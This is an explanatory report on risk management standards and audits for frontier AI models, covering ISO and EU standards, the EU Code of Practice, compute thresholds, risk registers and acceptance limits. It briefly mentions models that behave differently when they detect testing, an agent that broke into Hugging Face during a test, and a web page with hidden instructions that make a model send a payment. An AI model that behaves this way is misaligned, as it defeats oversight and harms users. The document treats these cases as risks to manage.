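# Risk management standards and voluntary audits for advanced AI models

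## What a standard is and which ones exist for general-purpose AI

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body or an industry body publishes agreed requirements, so that someone can check a product or an organisation against them. Standards exist for screw threads, for example, and for how medical device makers manage risk to patients.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the company that trains the model and is responsible for managing its risks (the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the term "provider"). As of December 2026, there is no agreed standard for how a developer should manage the risks of a frontier model. This became a practical problem when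 six US companies agreed, in a White House accord of September 2026, to hire external auditors by the end of the year. In an audit, an independent party checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, but the companies and their auditors have no common criteria to use.

### Laws, codes, company frameworks and standards

A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Legislators usually write laws in general terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that can arise from such models, but it does not list the tests they should run. A standard can supply that detail. Following a standard is normally voluntary, though a law or contract can give a company strong reasons to do so. A code of practice in the EU's sense is also voluntary,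 and it shows companies one way to meet a particular legal duty. Under a company's own safety framework, the developer writes and interprets the rules for when a model needs more safeguards, and can rewrite them.

A standard's wording determines what an auditor can do. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A developer must meet every applicable requirement to claim conformity, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations. Even a developer that follows a recommendation that it "should consider" a test only has to think about the test briefly.

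A process standard specifies what an organisation must do, while a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve. A hypothetical process clause might read: "The developer shall test each new model for its ability to break into computer networks, and keep the results." A hypothetical performance clause might read: "The safeguards shall block at least 99 of every 100 requests in a stated set of requests for help with an attack." (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm.) Process clauses remain useful as tests change because they do not depend on one particular test, but a developer can carry out every step and still release a dangerous model. A performance clause is only as good as the measure it uses. If attackers find a new way of phrasing their requests, a high score on the old set is little evidence that the safeguards will block the new ones.

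Conformity assessment means checking whether an organisation meets a standard's requirements. The organisation itself, a customer or an independent body can do the check, and an independent body may also issue a certificate. Checks differ in assurance level, which is how much confidence they can give, depending on their access, depth and duration. A two-week review of a developer's documents and a six-month assessment with access to the model might both conclude that the developer conforms, but the second would give more confidence in that conclusion.

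In the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities who doubt its compliance must prove that it falls short of the law. A company can instead show compliance in some other way. To create a harmonised standard, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a request to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text. The Commission then reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, at which point the presumption takes effect.

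The presumption extends only to what the standard covers. For the AI Act, the Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but only for high-risk AI systems, which are applications in fields such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The request does not cover general-purpose models.

### The stages of risk management, and two meanings of risk

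Most documents on AI risk take their sequence of stages from ISO 31000:2018, a set of guidelines for organisations of any kind. To illustrate its five stages, suppose a developer wants to release a model that might help people break into computer networks.

1. **Scope, context and criteria.** The developer decides which models and activities the process covers and sets a risk acceptance criterion, the rule, fixed in advance, that says how much risk is tolerable. Frontier developers mostly use a capability threshold here: a level of model ability that triggers stated safeguards and stands in for a level of risk.
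2. **Identification.** The developer looks for the ways in which harm could come about. A criminal might, for instance, use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software.
3. **Analysis.** The developer estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Their results depend on elicitation (the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability) and on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test, which can change how it behaves).
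4. **Evaluation.** The developer compares the estimated risk with the criterion. Confusingly, "evaluation" in ISO 31000 means this comparison, whereas AI developers use the word for the tests themselves.
5. **Treatment.** The developer adds safeguards and estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains after them. If it is still too high, the work goes back a stage or more.

The organisation also consults, monitors and keeps records throughout. Frontier developers have added two ideas that ISO 31000 lacks. One is marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as what a criminal could already do with a search engine. The other is the safety case, which comes from older safety-critical industries and is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

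ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards, considers only harm, and defines risk by how probable and how severe that harm is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) keeps the stages of ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content of each stage, because Guide 51 is meant to protect people, while ISO 31000 is meant for managing an organisation.

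How a standard defines risk can change how large a risk appears, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a certain cyberattack. The attack would cost the public $10 billion, of which courts could make the developer pay $100 million. The expected loss to the public is $10 million a year. The expected loss to the developer is $100,000 a year, which a large company might well accept. If the developer insures itself against the $100 million, it has "treated" the risk under ISO 31000, which counts transferring or simply accepting a risk as treatment. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction" instead, and insurance does not qualify because the public's expected loss is still $10 million.

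Under ISO 31000, a company chooses whether to make public safety one of its objectives. But most of the people who would be harmed by a frontier model are outside the company. This seems a good reason for a frontier standard to define risk as Guide 51 does.

### What the existing documents cover

ISO/IEC 23894:2023 applies the ISO 31000 risk management process to AI. It contains only guidance, not requirements, so an auditor cannot find a developer in breach of it. The guidance covers, for example, which people to consider when setting the scope, including customers, suppliers, regulators and affected communities.

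ISO/IEC 42001:2023 does contain requirements, and companies can be certified against it. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and reviews it uses to govern its work with AI. The organisation determines its own role (for instance, producer, provider or customer of AI) and sets its own objectives. A developer could in principle be certified without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. Ziosi and colleagues note that both standards mainly address narrow AI, which is built for a limited task. The intended use of such a system indicates most of what needs checking. A general-purpose model has no comparably limited set of uses, and most organisations do not systematically list its possible misuses.

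The Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. It asked for a new standard, and the result is EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, chiefly in support of Article 17, which sets duties for providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The standard changes little for developers of general-purpose models. A developer that also sells a high-risk system can use EN 18286 for that system, but doing so gives no presumption of conformity for the underlying model.

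In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary guidance for all kinds of AI, organised into four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (finding risks in context), Measure (rating the system) and Manage (deciding what to do about the risks). The framework recommends that if a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. However, each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so it decides when this recommendation applies.

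Berkeley's profile comes closest to the needs of a frontier developer. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapted NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for companies that build large models. Their minimum steps include the following:

- revisit the main risk steps at each decision to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment;
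- set risk-tolerance thresholds;
- identify foreseeable misuse, such as help with cyber, chemical or biological weapons;
- have people attack the model to find its dangerous abilities and weaknesses;
- keep track of important risks even where nobody can yet measure them.

This guidance is much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, but it is voluntary, and developers choose their own risk thresholds. One developer could accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per year and another 1 in 10,000, and both would have followed the instruction to set thresholds.

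### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone further with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting from October 2024, and stakeholders commented in writing on three drafts (Farrell and Emborg, 2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Farrell and Emborg, who work on AI policy at Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, estimate that there are 5 to 15 such companies worldwide.

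A developer that signs the Safety and Security chapter makes ten commitments:

1. **Safety and Security Framework:** write down how the company will assess and manage systemic risk, including what triggers an evaluation.
2. **Systemic risk identification:** search for risks in a structured way, with inventories, scenarios and expert advice.
3. **Systemic risk analysis:** gather evidence on each risk and estimate it.
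4. **Systemic risk acceptance determination:** decide, before going further, whether the risks are acceptable.
5. **Safety mitigations:** put safeguards on the model and its use.
6. **Security mitigations:** protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised release.
7. **Safety and Security Model Reports:** report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, and keep the report current.
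8. **Systemic risk responsibility allocation:** name the people who oversee, own, monitor and check risk, and give them resources.
9. **Serious incident reporting:** notify the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, within two to fifteen days depending on severity, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025).
10. **Additional documentation and transparency:** keep detailed records, for at least ten years.

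Commitments 2 to 5 run through the same stages as ISO 31000, with the difference that they concern harm to society throughout.

The Code is not legally binding, but the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that developers can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. Companies that have not signed must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta or the Chinese developers.

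Signing the code still gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. In a July 2026 opinion on another code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content, the Commission wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (quoted in Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*). The difference has some urgency for model developers because the AI Office has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations.

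The Code also isn't written as a list that an auditor could simply work through. In October 2026 the EU published DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 alone. It contains a legal analysis of the commitment's three measures, a comparison with practice in other safety-critical industries, and a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying. Before this, auditors would have had to write their own checklists, which might have differed.

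### The decision to wait with standards for models

The Code is meant to serve until harmonised standards for models exist, and the Commission has chosen not to request them yet. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to test the Code first and base standards on that experience. Waiting makes sense because frontier developers' practices are still new, and a committee that standardised them now might choose the wrong ones. But it also means companies may have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and Bertuzzi adds that changes in technology and regulation could make the standards less relevant anyway.

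The decision still appears to stand as of December 2026. The harmonised standard that took effect in October covers high-risk systems, and there is no public sign of a request for a standard for models.

The history of the high-risk standards suggests how long the wait could be. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021, and its first standard for the Act came five years later. By October 2025 the work was so late that, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group and allowed drafts to skip the final vote after a successful public enquiry. EU legislators later acknowledged, in a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), that the late standards had contributed to a heavier compliance burden than expected. Speed also has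 drawbacks, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns a November 2026 request for more openness in the same process.

A Commission proposal now before the European Parliament and the Council would cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also let other standards organisations contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised, as it plausibly is for frontier AI. On these averages, a standard requested in January 2027 would still not be ready until about 2031, or 2033 without the reform.

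### Three kinds of open problem

Whoever writes the first standard for frontier models will face unsettled questions. In an April 2026 paper, Marta Ziosi, a former vice-chair of the Code's working group on risk assessment, and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and collected the open problems. They sort the problems into three kinds and deliberately propose no solutions.

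On some questions, researchers do not agree on the facts or the methods. A plausible example is whether a test still predicts a model's behaviour once the model detects that it is being tested. A committee cannot settle such a question by vote, so for now a standard can at most require developers to state their method and its known weaknesses.

Aviation and nuclear regulators express tolerable risk as a likelihood of a given harm, but frontier AI developers mostly express it as a capability threshold. A model that crosses the threshold shows that harm is possible, but the threshold leaves out much of what determines how likely that harm is, such as who the attackers are. Standard-setters have to choose between these approaches or find a way to connect them.

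In cases of **poor implementation**, people broadly agree on what to do, and it fits the established frameworks, but organisations do it badly or not at all. Listing foreseeable misuse is one such practice. The natural remedy is a firm requirement, checked by an audit.

The paper lists ten open problems in the planning stage, which covers scope, objectives and criteria. It classifies five as conflicts with established risk management, five as failures of implementation, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. If that is right, standard-setters could start writing the opening clauses of a standard without waiting for new research, though they would have to take sides on the conflicts.

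Some of the labels are debatable. The paper treats the inconsistent use of marginal risk as a problem of implementation, but different developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. That looks more like disagreement about what to measure than poor execution of an agreed method. The paper presents its list as illustrative, and it leaves out monitoring, recording and reporting to keep the work manageable, although an auditor would rely heavily on them.

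## Deciding which models, activities and risks the standard covers

A standard for frontier models needs a scope clause near the start so that developers and auditors know what the later clauses apply to. Mistakes in the scope affect the rest of the standard. For example, if it leaves out models that a company uses only internally, an auditor has no basis for asking about them, even if the testing clauses are good.

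### Which models

The AI Act sorts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model of roughly this size, at about 3.8 × 10^25, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

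The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission had first proposed 10^22. Even at 10^23, the research organisation Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models over the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That is far too many for a standard that expects months of testing per model.

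The main advantage of compute is that developers know it early, because they plan and reserve computing power before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but guide its enforcement, tell developers to estimate the total beforehand. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. They can argue that a model should be left out because it is less capable than the most advanced ones, but they must supply evidence, and their duties continue in the meantime. The Commission does not accept a model's safeguards as a reason to leave it out.

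Compute thresholds are also fairly easy to game. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the guidelines, the compute for generating the training data counts towards the small model's total (unless the data are public), but the compute for training the larger model does not. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on training a large model, 1 × 10^24 on generating data with it, and 4 × 10^24 on training a small model with those data. The small model may have much of the large model's ability, but its total is only 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The Commission regards a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, which might stop companies from avoiding the threshold by distilling their own models. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error in estimates, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really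 have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

Better training methods also produce more capable models from the same compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses more of the models that matter. The Commission can change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items that could wait.

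A standard could instead test directly for capability. This would catch a small but dangerous model, but only after the developer has trained it. A company that wants to stay outside the standard could also test half-heartedly or choose tests that its model does badly on. Another problem is that the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise over time. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack could then drop out of scope because competitors had released better ones, even though its own abilities had not changed.

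Company size, which some US state laws use as a criterion, is easy to check from the accounts but is a poor guide to how advanced a company's models are. A small company with rich investors can train a frontier model, and a large group could stay under a size threshold by placing its model in a small subsidiary, unless the standard counted the whole group.

The most workable scope clause probably combines compute with capability. A model above the compute threshold would be covered automatically, and the developer would have to show why it should be exempt. For models below the threshold, the EU relies on the Commission, which can designate a model as having systemic risk. A voluntary standard has no such authority behind it, so it would need to specify the tests and scores that bring a smaller model into scope.

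### Modified, merged and open-weight models

Many companies fine-tune another developer's model, or train it further for their own purposes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still said in April 2026 that such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

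For a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff for modifications is 10^25. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model stays outside the rules, while one that uses 1.5 × 10^25 becomes a provider and has to notify the Commission and manage the modified model's systemic risks. If a modifier doesn't know the base model's figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company that used 5 × 10^24 would then become a provider too. A developer can therefore bring some of its customers under the rules by keeping its compute figure secret.

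Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may need only a tiny fraction of the original compute. This could count as a significant change in systemic risk, but a modifier who reads the FAQ would reasonably conclude it was outside the rules. Small modifications can also add up. Three companies could each in turn spend 8 × 10^24 operations on the same base model and all stay outside the rules, even though together they had added 80% to its training compute.

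Someone has to be responsible for these smaller changes. The European Commission justifies its rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A standard could make this explicit: "Where others will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer shall test a version that it has fine-tuned to remove the safeguards."

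Such a clause would matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the guidelines, if a developer uploads its model to a public site, the developer remains the provider, not the site. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the original models. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each are below the 10^25 threshold, but merging them produces a model that exceeds it, at 1.2 × 10^25.

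### Which stages of work

The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, in which the model learns general abilities from a large body of data. The lifecycle includes everything the developer does with the model afterwards, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues throughout.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens a company's European job applicants would meet this test, but one that only helps the company's researchers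 write code for the next model might not.

Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, gives it to its own engineers in May and releases it in October. A standard that applied only from release would not cover the first nine months, including five when the model was already in use inside the company. Harm can occur before release, as it did in July 2026, when an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the agent ran on two OpenAI models.

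Covering everything would be expensive because developers run many small experiments, and auditing each one would add little safety. A reasonable compromise is for the standard to apply from the large pre-training run onwards, and to require a new risk assessment before the model first gets access to tools or networks inside the company.

### Which risks

Systemic risk in the AI Act's sense extends to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The EU Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory to its Safety and Security chapter must assess:

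- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where a model helps people to make or use such weapons;
- cyber offence, where it helps them to attack computer systems;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, where a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Signatories also have to list other possible risks of the kinds in the Act's definition, drawing on general research, information about the model and similar models, and reports of incidents. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic for this model. In July 2026 the AI Office added that how people use a model after release should inform this assessment, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a report in the German trade press.

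It is debatable whether a standard should go beyond a short list of catastrophic risks. One argument for a short list is that it leaves more time for each risk. A team with 1,000 hours for risk assessment can spend 250 on each of four risks, but only 50 on each of twenty. Another is that much discrimination depends on how a particular employer or agency uses a model, and the AI Act already has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Harms to people's rights are also hard to assess with the usual methods. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests of a model's performance do not reveal these harms, and that researchers disagree about whether they can be put in risk management terms.

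Barrett and colleagues list "correlated bias and discrimination" among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic, alongside weapons and loss of control. Correlation matters because it can lead many employers to wrongly reject the same person. If ten employers use unrelated screening tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten tools run on the same model and share its errors, the chance could be as high as one in ten. None of the employers would notice, because each would still see an error rate of 10%.

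The developer is much better placed to find this kind of error than any single employer, so correlated discrimination seems to belong in a standard for models. Harms from one organisation's use of a model fit better in the rules for that use. A standard could require deep testing for the named risks, a lighter search for the rest, and written reasons for each risk the developer sets aside.

### How developers find risks

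The easiest way to identify risks is to start from a taxonomy such as the AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks that others have described into categories. MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues tactics for attacking AI systems, can serve a similar purpose. Taxonomies reduce blind spots and give different teams a common vocabulary, but they take a long time to build, and a long list can look complete when it is not. Many databases of past incidents are also incomplete because they depend on voluntary reports. They contain the incidents that attracted attention, which may not be the most likely or the most severe.

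Expert elicitation means asking people with relevant knowledge, such as virologists or bank fraud investigators, how things could go wrong. Their answers depend on who is in the room. A structured method helps to keep the discussion from stopping at the obvious cases, and engineers have several, which Ziosi and colleagues review:

- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For an agent that fixes software bugs, "more" might prompt the team to ask how it could contact more computers than it should.
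- The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a looser version, in which the team asks questions such as "What if the user leaves the agent running overnight?"
- A fishbone diagram starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes.
- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) divides a system into parts and asks how each could fail, and with what effect.

Engineers designed these methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. Even the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its parts and functions the way an engineer can list the valves in a chemical plant. The fishbone method still works fairly well under great uncertainty because it starts from the harm, but it is poorly suited to causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between developers.

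Developers also need to consider a model's affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do. The same model may be fairly harmless as a chatbot but dangerous as an agent with a company's passwords. Many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and cover affordances less systematically. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists autonomy, access to tools, how a company releases the model and whether safeguards can be removed among the factors that can influence systemic risk.

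Developers need to search for misuse risks separately from other risks. A standard could require the developer to pair each important capability with different kinds of attacker, such as a lone amateur, a criminal group and a state. For each pair, the developer would write down what the attacker wants, what the model adds and what else the attacker would need. An auditor could check whether the developer had done this for every pair.

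### What a risk register must record

Developers commonly collect the results in a risk register. A bare list of risks is of little use to an outsider, who cannot tell from it how the developer found them or what it left out. Ziosi and colleagues write that a register should also document the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods, and the changes from version to version. A hypothetical entry shows why each of these matters:

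- Risk: a user without security training has the model find and exploit a flaw in a water company's remote-access software, and the company loses control of its pumps for two days.
- Sources: the model's ability to find software flaws, and its access to a tool for running code.
- Method: a SWIFT workshop on 12 March with six people, two of them from outside the company.
- Assumptions: customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, and it has no internet access.
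- Existing safeguards: a filter on requests, which the developer has tested only in English.
- Owner: the head of cyber safety.
- Change on 3 June: the product team gave the model internet access.

An auditor can trace this entry from the workshop notes to the June change, see that one assumption no longer holds, and ask whether anyone reassessed the risk. Without the recorded assumption, nothing in the entry would show that the June change affected it. The register should also keep the risks the developer considered and rejected, with the reasons. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether the team judged a risk too unlikely or never thought of it.

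### Supply chains and unforeseen misuse

Where to draw the system's boundary remains an open problem. Suppose one company develops a model, a second connects it to a search tool and a payment service, and a third sells the result to banks. A web page could contain hidden instructions that cause the model to send a payment. Each company might have an accurate register for its own part, yet none of the registers might include the dangerous combination. There is no standard way to list such dependencies or divide responsibility for them, though some government agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system.

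The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems treat linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so that companies cannot escape the rules by splitting a system up. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The same idea is harder to apply to model developers, who may not know what their customers have connected to the model. Barrett and colleagues suggest that each organisation should take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act, or substantially more of both than others in the chain. This is sensible, but an auditor would need something firmer, such as a written agreement between the companies about who tests which connection.

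Misuse that nobody foresaw is harder still, because a standard cannot require a developer to list it. The standard can require the developer to monitor how people use the model and add what it learns to the register, but this works poorly for open-weight models because they run on other people's computers. After an incident, almost any misuse looks "reasonably foreseeable", so an auditor needs to judge the developer's search for possible misuse by what the team could have known at the time.

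Comparing the register with later events would be a partial check. If a model had 20 known misuse incidents in its first year and the register had described 14 of them beforehand, the developer missed 30%. Nobody yet knows what a good figure would be, and developers could improve their figure by writing entries vague enough to match almost anything.

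## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

After listing a model's risks, a developer has to decide how much of each risk it will tolerate, and it should do so before testing the model. By the time the results arrive, the company may have announced a release date and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and people under that pressure can usually find a reason to accept a bad result.

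*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists protection against motivated reasoning among the benefits of setting risk limits in advance. Suppose a developer tests in June whether its model can break into computer networks, and the model completes 64 of 100 tasks. If the company wrote down in March that it would add safeguards at 60, there is little room to dispute that it should add them. If it wrote nothing down, someone could propose a limit of 70 after the test, and nobody could prove that the result had prompted the proposal. A drawback, according to the paper, is that a firm limit gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. An auditor therefore has to check the estimate as well as when the limit was set.

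Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change a criterion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. These changes may well be improvements, but outsiders can judge that only if the developer keeps the old wording and records which test results it had already seen when it made the change.

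### Forms of criterion

The most direct way to set an acceptable level of risk is to put a numerical limit on harm. A developer might state that the chance of its models contributing to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. The developer can compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons by using the same unit for both.

A numerical risk limit means little unless it is clear which dangers and what period it covers. US regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about as strict, because 3 × 30 = 90. Someone who saw only the two numbers might think the regulators had more than tripled the risk they accept. Similarly, if a limit covers only harm within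 12 months, a developer can leave out the risk of a biological weapon that would take a group three years to build.

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British safety law, requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Many industries combine it with two numerical limits. An activity cannot go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, the company does not have to do more if the risk is below the lower limit, and ALARP applies in between. Suppose a cyberattack that would cause $10 billion of damage has a 3 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A filter that costs $2 million a year and lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000 prevents expected damage of $2 million a year, so the developer should add it. A further measure that costs $200 million a year and halves the remaining chance prevents only $500,000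 of expected damage a year, so the developer could reasonably decline to add it. Critics call ALARP vague, and it does not specify where between these two cases the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

Most frontier developers use capability thresholds instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies and lists these thresholds among the elements the policies share. Capability thresholds are attractive because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than anyone can estimate how many people will misuse it. However, a company that picks a threshold without considering risk may set it far too high or far too low.

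Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers first set a limit on the risk of a harm, then work out how a capability could lead to that harm, and then look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. For example, the limit might be 1 in 100,000 a year, and a model that can guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure might raise the risk to 4 in 100,000. The capability threshold should then be set no higher than that ability, and the safeguards it triggers must remove at least three-quarters of the risk.

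A tier is a band of capability, and a developer can add a safety margin so that its duties begin before a model reaches the next band. If a tier starts at 70 tasks out of 100 and the testers think they may have underestimated the model by up to 10 tasks, the developer should act at 60. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, though without a numerical margin. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two levels, in its upcoming model Astra. It tightened its controls on Astra at once and confirmed the rating only on 1 September.

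### Why figures from other industries do not carry over

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion (10^-9) per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) per plant and year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million (10^-6). Each of these figures depends on features of its own industry, which is a reason not to copy one directly into a standard for AI.

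The aviation limit is 10^-9 catastrophes per hour of flight. A widely used AI model might run for a billion hours a year, so the same hourly limit would permit an average of one catastrophe a year. An AI-assisted catastrophe could also kill far more people than a plane crash, which mostly harms the people on one aircraft.

The nuclear figures are for the risk to one person, and a plant mainly endangers people who live nearby. US nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI model could harm people anywhere. If all 8 billion people faced an extra one-in-a-million risk of death from AI each year, about 8,000 people would die each year on average, which few would call broadly acceptable.

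Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but these limits vary widely. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly risk of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10^-6 to 10^-11, a factor of 100,000, so a standard-setter could find a precedent for almost any number.

Aviation also has good accident statistics, whereas frontier AI has few past incidents. Attackers also change their methods in response to AI safeguards. The benefits of AI are hard to compare too. US regulators set their nuclear safety goals partly by comparison with coal, the competing way to generate electricity, but general-purpose AI has no obvious alternative.

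### Dividing a limit among ten developers

Even if a government set a risk limit for society as a whole, someone would have to turn it into a limit for each company. Suppose the government decides that the chance of an AI-assisted attack with at least 1,000 deaths must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year, and that ten developers have models that could contribute to one. If each developer takes 1 in 10,000 as its own limit, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000. To stay within society's limit, the ten developers could divide it equally, which would give each a limit of 1 in 100,000. A developer with five models on the market would then have a limit of 1 in 500,000 for each model.

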